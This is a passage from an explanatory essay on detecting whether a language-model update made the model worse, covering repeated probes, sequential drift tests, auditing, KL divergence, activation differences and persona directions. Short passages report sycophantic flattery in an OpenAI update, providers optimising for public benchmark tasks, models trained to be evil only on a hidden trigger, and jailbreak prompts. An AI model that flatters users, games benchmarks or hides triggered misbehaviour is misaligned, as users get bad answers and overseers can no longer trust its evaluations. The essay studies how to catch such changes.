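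Making the probe resemble real use covers more of these cases, but the probe quickly stops being cheap. At the GPT-4.1 price used for the $0.14 estimate, sending "x" after a 100,000-token document would cost about 30 cents per request, or about $2,600 a year at one request per hour without any discount for repeated text.

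## What does repeating the same probe add?

Many monitors send the same prompts every hour or every day. This repetition makes the result for those prompts more precise and can show when a change began, but it adds much less to what an evaluator knows about other tasks.

### What more runs can shrink

The earlier formula for estimating a shared change treated all measurement error as one quantity, $E$. Suppose an evaluator tests $T$ slices of $n$ items each, and runs every item $K$ times on the old version and $K$ times on the new one. The average change then differs from the shared change by a random amount with variance

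$$\frac{L}{T} + \frac{I}{Tn} + \frac{R}{TnK}.$$

$L$ is the variance of task-specific changes between slices, as before. $I$, the source of data noise, is the variance of the true change between items within a slice. $R$, the prediction noise, is the variance from running an item only once on each version. More runs shrink only the last term, more items shrink the last two, and only more slices shrink all three.

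The earlier example had standard deviations of 2 points for shared changes, 4 for task-specific changes and 3 for measurement error on a slice of about 190 items. If the data part of that error were half the prediction part, roughly as Wang found on MATH500, ten runs per item would reduce the error from 3 points to 1.6, but no number of runs could reduce it below 1.3.

Under the more generous assumption that repetition removes all measurement error, the table shows what fraction of the average observed change the evaluator should attribute to a shared change.

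| Runs per item | One slice | Five slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Repeating a probe on one slice narrows the error bar for that slice, but barely narrows the one for the shared change. After one run per item, the 95% interval for a ten-point fall in physics extends about 6 points either side. Unlimited runs would shrink that interval to nothing, but the interval for the shared change would narrow only from 3.6 points either side to 3.5. The extra runs show only that the model got worse at physics, though a reader who sees a large fall with a tiny error bar may feel sure that the whole model got worse.

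Developers can make a similar mistake when they test two models on the same questions at regular intervals during training and treat each lead as new confirmation that one is better. If the questions happen to suit that model, it will lead every time. Wang therefore considers such comparisons invalid in theory, though usable when prediction noise dominates. In an example from SWE-bench Verified, a paired comparison put one model ahead by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive saved copies of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors, which made an unclear result convincing for that kind of task.

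### Thirty looks at an unchanged model

If an evaluator runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

This is the same problem as testing many slices, except that monitoring has no fixed end. A Bonferroni correction for 30 days would set the daily threshold at 0.17%, but without an end date there is no total number of tests to divide by. Any fixed threshold will eventually produce a false alarm. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper on monitoring machine-learning systems, warns that even small error rates add up to frequent alerts when a system watches many quantities continuously, and that staff tire of them. It also notes that researchers tend to evaluate detectors by how well they catch artificial changes and to overlook false alarms.

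The problem is milder if the evaluator adds each day's results to a growing pool and retests the whole pool, because successive tests share most of their data. The chance of a false alarm still rises to about 14% after five tests and 25% after 20. An evaluator who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result, even if the model has not changed.

### Adding up small falls

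Cumulative-sum tests, which come from industrial quality control, look for many small deviations in the same direction. AI Stupid Level, a website that repeatedly tests commercial models, uses one called the Page-Hinkley test. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives the rule. Each day the detector calculates

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (\bar x_t - x_t - \delta),$$

where $x_t$ is the day's score, $\bar x_t$ is the average score since the detector last restarted and $\delta$ is a small allowance. It raises an alarm when $m_t$ exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than a threshold $\lambda$. For coding and reasoning, the site sets $\delta$ to 1 point and $\lambda$ to 30 points on a 100-point scale.

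While nothing changes, good and bad days roughly cancel out and the allowance pulls the sum down. Suppose a model with a long record of scoring 80 drops to 75. Each day then adds about $5 - 1 = 4$ points, so the alarm goes off on the eighth day. A 20-point drop on a single day adds only 19 points, which isn't enough to set off the alarm.

The detector is much slower when it has only a short record, because new low scores quickly pull down the average they are compared with. The site lets a detector raise alarms after ten days of results. If the model scored 80 on each of those days and then dropped to 75, the alarm would take 16 days instead of eight. If it dropped to 77, the sum would rise by only about 12 points before the average caught up, so there would be no alarm unless noise raised the sum further. In AI Stupid Level's simulations, the detector caught 84% to 91% of three-point drops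 within 30 days, so the simulations presumably used a longer record. The detector also restarts whenever the site changes a test, so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a worse model. After each restart, it can't raise an alarm for ten days and is less sensitive for some time afterwards.

The Page-Hinkley test rarely gives false alarms, but their frequency depends on how much the daily scores vary. In the same simulations, a detector monitoring an unchanged model gave one false alarm about every 4,400 days when daily scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. When the standard deviation was 5 points, it gave one about every 180 days, which would mean about one false alarm a week across 25 models.

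### Betting on a change

Another kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The evaluator starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each result, bets part of the money on the model having changed. If the model has not changed, the odds are fair, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change.

Take the paired comparison from the earlier 50-item example. If neither version is better, each flipped item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A bettor who stakes 40% of their money on losses multiplies it by 1.4 after each lost item and by 0.6 after each gained one. Seven losses and two gains turn one dollar into

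$$1.4^7 \times 0.6^2 \approx 3.79.$$

To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator raises an alarm when the bettor's money reaches $1/0.05 = 20$ dollars. If the model were unchanged and the bettor had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, then playing until that point and stopping would yield more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The 5% limit covers all the checks together, so the evaluator can check after every item and stop at any time.

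Betting is somewhat slower than the ordinary test. With 100 items, 14 losses and 4 gains would be significant there, but the bettor would have only 14.40 dollars. At the same ratio of losses to gains, the bettor needs about 20 flipped items, or roughly 110 items in all, to reach significance.

A real change takes longer to detect after a long quiet period. After 50 losses and 50 gains, a bettor who kept staking 40% would have less than a fiftieth of a cent, and would then need about 80 flipped items to detect a real change instead of 20. Staking less when there is no sign of a change reduces this delay. The evaluator can also start again with a new dollar each month, but then the 5% limit applies to each month separately. The Page-Hinkley test in effect restarts whenever its sum reaches a new low, so it can respond quickly after a quiet year but can't limit false alarms over the whole time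 it runs.

### Auditing a behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied betting to behaviour such as toxicity. In the first phase, an auditor establishes how the approved model behaves on a set of prompts, using a scoring program that rates each answer from 0 to 1. In the second, the auditor takes prompts one by one and compares the approved model's score $b$ with the current model's score $b'$. Each prompt multiplies the auditor's money by

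$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the betting rule, a small neural network trained only on the earlier prompts. Its output lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the money can't become negative. Learning the rule lets the test find changes that a comparison of average toxicity would miss, such as a few additional extremely toxic answers balanced by many slightly milder ones.

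The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the auditor will ignore. The test measures a change by the biggest average gap between $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ that any permitted network could produce. If that gap is at most $\varepsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which is never more than 1, so the 5% limit still holds. With enough prompts, the test will detect any larger change, provided the network learns well enough.

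To try the test, Richter and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give unsafe answers and saved ten copies of each during training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 in almost 80% of trials. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, to detect copies that had changed more.

When both sets of answers came from the same model, the betting test gave one false alarm in 72 trials of up to 4,000 prompts. An ordinary test, repeated after every 25 prompts, gave four. This difference is weak evidence that repeated testing increases false alarms, and in theory the ordinary test should have given many more. It may have given so few because both sets of answers were to the same prompts, which made them more alike than the independent samples the test assumes.

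The researchers also trained five versions of Llama 3 on different mixtures of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and all five became more toxic. The test detected the change in every version in every trial when the tolerance was only as large as the effect of changing settings such as the temperature. The most toxic version had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

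Choosing the tolerance is difficult. In a translation experiment, the researchers set it to the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's scores. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model, in nearly every trial after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both, it found no difference in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was about 55% higher. The worked examples had improved the larger Llama almost as much, so the gap between the models fell within the tolerance. The units don't help much in choosing a tolerance either, because some estimates of the distance between models kept growing as the network received more data.

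An alarm from this test concerns one behaviour on one kind of prompt, so the limit set by $L$ still applies. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only after a particular trigger.

### Repeats that are not independent

Even a betting test can mislead if several results come from the same fault. Requests sent close together may reach the same server, as they did during the routing error of 2025. If a faulty server gives 50 bad answers in ten minutes, the bettor wins repeatedly because of one fault. The test correctly detects a problem, but the number of bad answers overstates the evidence for a lasting change.

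Variation between days can have a similar effect. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports an analysis of 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models. The standard deviation was 2.8 points within a day and 8.4 points between daily medians. The site says it doesn't know the cause, and that changes to its own tests may have contributed. If those figures applied to one model and its days were independent, the average of 24 readings from one day would have a standard error of about 8.4 points. Spreading the 24 readings over 24 days would reduce it to 1.8 points.

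Random error in a baseline shifts every later comparison in the same direction. Suppose an evaluator measures a model once a day, with a standard error of 3 points each time, and the first score, used as the baseline, is 5 points too high. Even if the model doesn't change, its scores over the next 30 days will appear to have fallen by about 5 points on average. If the evaluator treats the 30 comparisons as independent, that average fall will seem to be more than six standard errors from zero. The correct figure is about 1.6, because all 30 comparisons share the same baseline error. Measuring the baseline on several days, with at least as many runs as the later checks, would prevent most of this error.

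Fixed prompts can also leak into training data, because somebody publishes them or a provider keeps the requests it receives. A model trained on them may do better on the probe but not on other tasks, which could hide a real decline. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove this error, because the leak affects every run. AI Stupid Level now keeps most of its tasks private and says that providers optimised for them when they were public. It also varies the names and wording between rounds, which makes memorised answers less useful but may add noise.

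### One public tracker

AI Stupid Level tests each model on seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each. It also sends two small coding probes every hour and runs reasoning and tool-use tests daily, except for a few models whose runs visitors pay for. The company says that subscriptions, data licensing and investors fund it, and that it bars AI providers from investing. It sells monitoring, so it benefits when people worry that models are getting worse, but it has also published its own errors.

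The worst of these concerned the hourly probes. Until 13 September 2026, the site recorded an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without testing whether the fall was larger than noise. It had also been cutting answers off at 500 tokens, and it has since retracted all 446 incidents. A related fault mixed scores from tests with different scales into one series. Of the 1,635 change points and incidents still on record, 1,145 are change points from that series, so a large count on such a site is poor evidence that models keep getting worse.

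The hourly check now compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the previous week. It raises an alarm only if the average has fallen by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. With 25 models, it runs 1,200 tests a day. If the p-value were the only condition, about six apparent falls a day would pass by chance, often in clusters because the periods overlap. The 12-point minimum therefore has to prevent most false alarms. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports that the check caught all 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50, after a median of four hours. This is good evidence that the check catches a collapse, but not that it reliably catches a 12-point fall.

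AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley test to detect slower declines. An earlier version gave seven alerts in 1,332 model-days, and the site couldn't link any of them to a change of model version. The site points out that this isn't a false-alarm rate, because some of the declines may have been real. It also had no confirmed declines in that period, so it couldn't estimate how many the detector would miss.

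The newer simulations fill some of that gap, but their results depend on how noisy the scores are. For tool use, the site measured noise over only nine days, finding a typical day-to-day standard deviation of 3.9 points, with models ranging from 2.1 to 7.2. False alarms become about 24 times as common when the noise rises from 3 points to 5, so a modest error in those estimates would matter. The site therefore uses a stricter rule for tool use, raising an alarm only when the sum exceeds 50 points on three consecutive daily runs. It expects about one false alarm every three to four months across all its models. But the stricter rule detects fewer than half of lasting three-point declines within 30 days, compared with 96% of five-point ones.

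On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level reported that all 75 of its detectors, three for each of 25 models, had enough data to raise an alarm and none had. If its simulations are right, a lasting fall of five points or more on its tests was unlikely unless the fall had begun recently. The result is much weaker evidence about other tasks. The coding test consists of 294 attempts a day at the same seven tasks. If changes varied between tasks as much as in the 190-item example, the estimated change across similar coding tasks would have a standard error of about 7.3 points after a day of testing and 7.0 after a month.

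In the same month, users complained that Claude left tasks unfinished. The tracker compares each model only with its own past results, so it would not detect a bad habit that a new model had since its release. Like other tests of the API, it would also miss a fault in Claude Code.

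## Can probabilities or internal activity show how far a change reaches?

Testing a model on every subject takes questions, correct answers and money. Comparing the old and new versions' probabilities or internal activity wouldn't require any grading. An evaluator could send both versions a large sample of ordinary requests about physics, law, code and other subjects, and see where they differ most. Those differences might show which subjects the update affected. The one-token probes can't show this, because almost any update shifts the probabilities after the letter "x".

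### Measuring the difference between two versions

The commonest measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old version gives answer $y$ the probability $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ and the new one gives it $p_{\text{new}}(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the new version gives less probability to answers the old one favoured.

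Likelihood drift needs only the probabilities of one particular text. The new version writes an answer of $T$ tokens, and the old version then scores the same tokens without writing anything itself. The drift is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_t)\big],$$

where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. If the new version typically finds each token twice as likely as the old one does, the drift is about 0.69. An evaluator can also do this in reverse, with an answer that the old version wrote.

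Representation drift compares activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. If $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the old and new versions at the same point in the same text, the drift is $1 - \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})$. It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

None of these measures depends on which answer is correct. Suppose a question has two options, and an update lowers the probability of the first from 60% to 40%. The KL divergence is 0.08, and the model now prefers the second option, which may be right or wrong. If the update instead lowers the probability from 99% to 70%, the KL divergence is 0.31, nearly four times as large, but the model still prefers the first option.

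### Predicting which answers will go wrong

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether such signals can identify negative flips. They studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They also included the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case.

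The main test used only items that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu first used a simple statistical model to predict flips from the new version's confidence, which was the probability of its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log probability of its tokens. They then added one signal at a time to see whether predictions improved. They scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen flip was ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen item the new version still got right, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives ranges over the five updates.

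| Benchmark | Score with confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift | Updates with a gain above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82 to 0.85 | not applicable | |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65 to 0.74 | not applicable | |
| GSM8K (simpler maths) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 1 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 |
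| MBPP (code) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 |

Confidence was the best predictor on multiple choice and was usually enough on simpler maths. Likelihood drift and token-by-token KL divergence helped most often on harder maths and code, but no signal was best on every task or update. Sheng and Lu hypothesise that confidence captures most of what matters when an answer is one letter, whereas a program can read fluently and still fail because of one line. Combining signals rarely predicted better than using the best one alone.

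The code results are the least certain because HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per update. A score based on ten flips and 33 other items has a standard error of about 0.1. The largest gain was 0.215, for Gemma, where confidence alone had done worse than guessing.

A symmetric version of KL divergence over the answer options raised the score by 0.126 to 0.334, to almost 1 in some cases, but this does not contradict the conclusion about multiple choice. If the old answer was right, any change of answer is a negative flip, so the signal largely reflects the flip itself. Sheng and Lu therefore left it out of the main comparison. An evaluator could learn nearly as much by checking whether the two versions chose the same letter.

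Without an answer key, an evaluator doesn't know which items the old version got right. When Sheng and Lu included all the items, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. An evaluator can't tell from low confidence whether a mistake is new or both versions get the question wrong. The score for likelihood drift sometimes fell less, for example from 0.80 to 0.76 on HumanEval for the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5.

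The old version's confidence did not reliably predict where flips would occur. On MMLU-Pro, flips were concentrated among questions on which the old version had been unsure, but this pattern was weaker on maths and code. It reversed in the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, where flips on MMLU-Pro came more often from questions on which Llama 2 had been confident.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases they present, because the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one had got right.

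These results concern single items within a benchmark, so they only partly support the original hope. Sheng and Lu fitted a separate rule for each benchmark and update, and didn't test whether a rule fitted on maths could be used to find flips in code. An evaluator who has graded only physics would have to assume that confidence or drift means the same thing in law, which is doubtful given the differences between benchmarks.

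### The dispute over KL divergence and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. It reported that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on others. If this held for real updates, an evaluator could estimate how much ability in law a model had lost after training on physics by measuring the KL divergence on physics alone.

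Most of the evidence comes from a small image network. The researchers trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so many solutions were equally accurate. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, and curves based on changes in activations explained 52% to 55%.

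They also tested the idea with an intervention, working out which set of correct labels would keep the network closest to its original distribution and training it on those. This network forgot less than any other with the same accuracy. That is better evidence that KL divergence matters for forgetting than a correlation would be, at least in this small network.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on maths, chemistry or tool use and measured how much it forgot on six unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence from the original model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates. Models trained by reinforcement learning diverged less from the original and forgot less than models trained to imitate example answers.

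Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but disagreed about KL divergence. (Howard Chen's group at Princeton was not involved in the 2023 study of GPT-4.) They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in performance on tasks the models hadn't been trained on. For the two smallest models, they compared this drop with KL divergence estimated from 100 examples of the new task. The correlation across 18 results was 0.52, so a straight line explains 27% of the variation, whereas the 71% is for a curve.

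Their individual results show why the correlation was so modest:

| Model and new task | Training | KL divergence | Average fall on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 points (a gain) |
| Llama 1B, instructions | Imitating a larger model | 61.1 | 26.2 points |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Imitating a larger model | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
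| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Imitating its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |

A larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting. A divergence of 70.6 on one task came with no forgetting, while a divergence of 3.0 on another came with a 14-point drop. KL divergence distinguished reinforcement learning from imitation every time, but in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of imitation, the model with the larger divergence forgot less.

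A later paper, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), also found mixed results. A larger KL divergence came with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation was calculated from only six results, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

Despite their dispute, both groups agree that when training methods differ greatly, the one that changes the model less on the new task tends to do less damage. But Chen and colleagues show that the same divergence can accompany very different amounts of damage, depending on the task, so an evaluator can't use it to predict how far performance on law will fall. Both groups also knew what the new task was, which outsiders usually don't.

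KL divergence is more dependable when an evaluator measures it on the task in question. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on an old task limits how far performance on that task can fall. A simple version follows from a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the two versions' complete answers, then

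$$\text{fall in average score} \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

A divergence of 0.0002 on a sample of legal questions would therefore limit the fall in score on those questions to one point, and finding this limit wouldn't require knowing the right answers. But the divergences of successive tokens add up. In an answer of 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.01 each, $D$ is 5 and the limit is above 1, so it doesn't rule out a fall of any size. A small enough divergence can rule out a large fall on a slice, but a large divergence doesn't show that the slice has got worse.

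### Small rises in perplexity, large losses in reasoning

An average over ordinary text can also miss serious damage. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and is lower when the model gives the actual words higher probabilities. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) altered some weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. Each matrix amplifies some directions in the model's activations more than others, and the researchers deleted the 1% it amplified most. They then compared the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles with its scores on five reasoning benchmarks.

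| Part of the model edited | Rise in perplexity | Average fall on five reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: choosing which earlier words to use | 0.10 | 19.4 points |
| Attention: passing on their content | 0.08 | 11.6 points |
| Layers that process each word separately | 0.14 | 15.3 points |
| All three | 0.22 | 27.4 points |
| Random directions, for comparison | 0.05 | 2.0 points |

If the model's perplexity had started at 6, a rise of 0.22 would mean that it assigned the typical word a probability only about 3.5% lower than before. Someone looking only at perplexity would probably have called the edited model almost unchanged. Perplexity rose by only a further 0.03 between a loss of 2 points and a loss of nearly 12.

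Other measurements suggest why the damage was uneven. After the edit, the model attended less to the words that mattered for the task and more often assigned a value to the wrong person or variable. One such error can make the answer to an arithmetic problem wrong, whereas most words in an encyclopedia article can be predicted without matching values to people or variables. The loss also extended beyond reasoning. An edit to attention lowered the score from 73.6 to 61.8 on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to in a long text, but lowered the score on a test of common sense by only 1.9 points.

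Shihab and colleagues searched for directions that reasoning depends on and deleted them, more precisely than an ordinary update would. Their result shows that a model can lose much of one ability while its probabilities on general text change little, but it doesn't show how often real updates cause this. An evaluator can reduce the risk of missing such a loss by measuring probabilities separately on each kind of task, instead of averaging over general text.

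### Reading what an update was about

The direction activations move can be more informative than the distance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the direction to work out what a model had been trained on. They fed 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and translated this difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

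The researchers also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance model began to recommend high-growth stocks.

To measure how much this helps, the researchers gave the activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to identify each model's training. They used 33 models, most of them trained on false facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game. With the activation results and five prompts to each model, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. With 50 prompts but no activation results, it did so in 39%. With the activation results, it got most of the specific details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

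An evaluator could use this when there are no release notes. A strong trace of medical language would be a good reason to test medicine first. But the trace shows what the training data were about, not whether the model got better or worse at that subject. The trace also appears in texts on every subject, so finding it in a legal document doesn't mean that legal answers have changed.

The method works best on updates whose training data has a single theme, unlike most commercial updates. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably, and when there were as many unrelated texts as training texts, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a kind of overfitting that occurs because every training example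 has the same theme. An update that mixes many kinds of data would probably leave a much fainter trace.

### Directions for character traits

Researchers can also look for a trait they already have in mind. A persona direction is roughly the average activation when a model shows a trait, such as malice or flattery, minus the average when it doesn't. If $v$ is that direction and $h$ is the activation during an answer, the projection

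$$\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

measures how strongly the trait is present. An evaluator could compare projections before and after an update on requests from many subjects, to see whether a new trait appears everywhere or only in some of them.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first step. The researchers trained models to adopt an evil character, and the projection was higher when the answers were more evil. One model showed the character only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the projection was high only then. Prompts that succeeded in getting around the models' safety training also raised the projection, while direct malicious requests left it near its usual level.

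The trigger result is a success for internal measurements, but they still depend on choosing the right prompts. As with conditional misalignment, an evaluator who never uses the trigger will probably see a normal projection as well as normal answers.

A direction found in one version of a model may also represent the trait poorly in the next. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked directions for evil and flattery through a model's first stage of training. The directions changed most early on but kept shifting throughout, and the shifts corresponded to different forms of the trait, such as more sadism or less indirect flattery. Updates after that stage may well change the directions less, but an evaluator should still find the direction again in each new version before treating a lower projection onto it as an improvement.

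### Who can use these methods

The measures an evaluator can use depend on their access to the models. They can calculate confidence from the new version alone if the endpoint returns the probabilities of the tokens it writes. Likelihood drift also requires the other version to score a text it didn't write, and a full KL divergence requires the probabilities of all possible tokens, or at least most of the likely ones. Representation drift, activation differences and persona directions require the models' internal activations. Sheng and Lu could compare representations for only three of their five updates, because the old and new activations had different lengths in the other two.

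Customers of a commercial model can rarely get more than its probabilities. Developers have both versions and all their activations, so before a release they could compare the two on thousands of requests without grading the answers. They would still have to decide what to look for. OpenAI might have caught the flattery in its April 2025 update by measuring a direction in the activations associated with it, but the company had no test for flattery and so might not have thought to look for that direction.

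## Which tasks should be sampled to settle the question?

To find out how far a change extends, an evaluator eventually has to grade more answers, and what they can conclude depends on how they choose the tasks. The easiest choice is a convenience slice, such as a public physics test or the kind of request that users complained about. Grading more items from that slice will measure the change there precisely, but any conclusion about law or history tasks will depend on assumptions about how changes spread across tasks.

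An evaluator who samples at random from the target population doesn't need those assumptions. If every request has the same chance of selection, the average change in the sample estimates the average change in the population, whatever mixture of shared and task-specific changes produced it. In the earlier example with 190 physics items, measurement error was 3 points and task-specific changes had a standard deviation of 4, so the physics result had a standard error of 5 points as an estimate for all subjects. If the evaluator instead draws 190 items at random from all subjects, the standard error is about 3 points.

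But a random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of a company's requests involve long documents in Hindi, a sample of 200 will include about four of them. A stratified sample instead sets the number of items from each group (stratum) in advance, for example each combination of domain, language and length. The estimate for the population is then

$$\hat d = \sum_h W_h\,\bar d_h, \qquad \mathrm{SE}^2 = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, s_h^2}{n_h},$$

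where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of all requests, $\bar d_h$ is the average change on its items, $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item changes and $n_h$ is the number of items. The weights allow the evaluator to test 50 long Hindi documents without exaggerating their importance.

Domain, language and length are sensible ways to stratify the tasks because changes have differed along all three. Llama's update lowered physics scores but not the overall average, reinforcement learning lowered scores on one test in Indic languages while raising them in English, and Claude Code's reasoning bug affected only sessions left idle for over an hour. The main benefit of stratifying is a usable estimate for each stratum. It makes little difference to the precision of the overall average. In the physics example, differences between subjects account for only about 1% of the variance between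 items.

Dividing tasks into too many strata leaves too few in each. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this with OpenHands, an open coding agent, in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. They assembled 1,000 test sets of 250 software bugs each and chose 10% of each set using earlier runs of the agent. They then checked how well that 10% predicted the score on the whole set in later runs with other models. The typical error was 7.3 points for a random choice and 7.2 when they stratified by the project a bug came from. Stratifying by how many earlier runs had fixed the bug lowered it to 5.0, but using both criteria raised it to 5.3.

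Even the best of these random sampling methods could be badly wrong. The largest error on any later run was 9.6 points for a typical draw and 22.9 points for the worst of 500 draws. Ayyad and colleagues reduced the risk of a bad draw by instead using a fixed rule that picks the bugs where the agent's earlier behaviour was most typical of its group.

### Small sets that predict a benchmark

Choosing tasks by their past results is also the idea behind small predictive benchmarks, which aim to estimate the score on thousands of questions from a few dozen. Many of them use item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its two-parameter form applies the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to single items, so a model of ability $\theta$ answers item $j$ correctly with probability

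$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

Here $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$, its discrimination, is the steepness of the curve. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a three-parameter version that also allows for lucky guesses. The evaluator estimates the items' parameters from the results of many earlier models, then needs only a few answers from a new model to estimate its $\theta$ and predict its other answers.

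One answer gives $a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$ units of information about ability. For a model with an ability of 2, an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 gives 0.105 units, because the model has about an 88% chance of getting it right. An item with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 2 gives 1 unit, nearly ten times as much.

Jo and Wilson point out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different items. If an updated model fails one item it used to pass, with a discrimination of 2, and passes two items it used to fail, each with a discrimination of 0.5, its accuracy rises but its estimated ability falls, because each item counts in proportion to its discrimination.

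Anchor items are another way to build a small set. The evaluator groups items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, runs only the most typical item in each group (the anchor), and weights its result by the group's share of the benchmark. If three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the benchmark and the model fails only the third anchor, its estimated score is 80%. *Scales++* (2025) compares such methods with one that doesn't need earlier models' results to choose items, because it chooses them by the mental skills they require.

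Fluid Benchmarking is adaptive, meaning that it picks each question based on the answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the questions' parameters from 102 models, then tested six others at many points during their training. To check whether the results applied beyond a single benchmark, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 when they used accuracy on ten random questions. With 500 questions, the two methods were nearly equal, at 8.3 and 9.1. The adaptive method also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100 drawn from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

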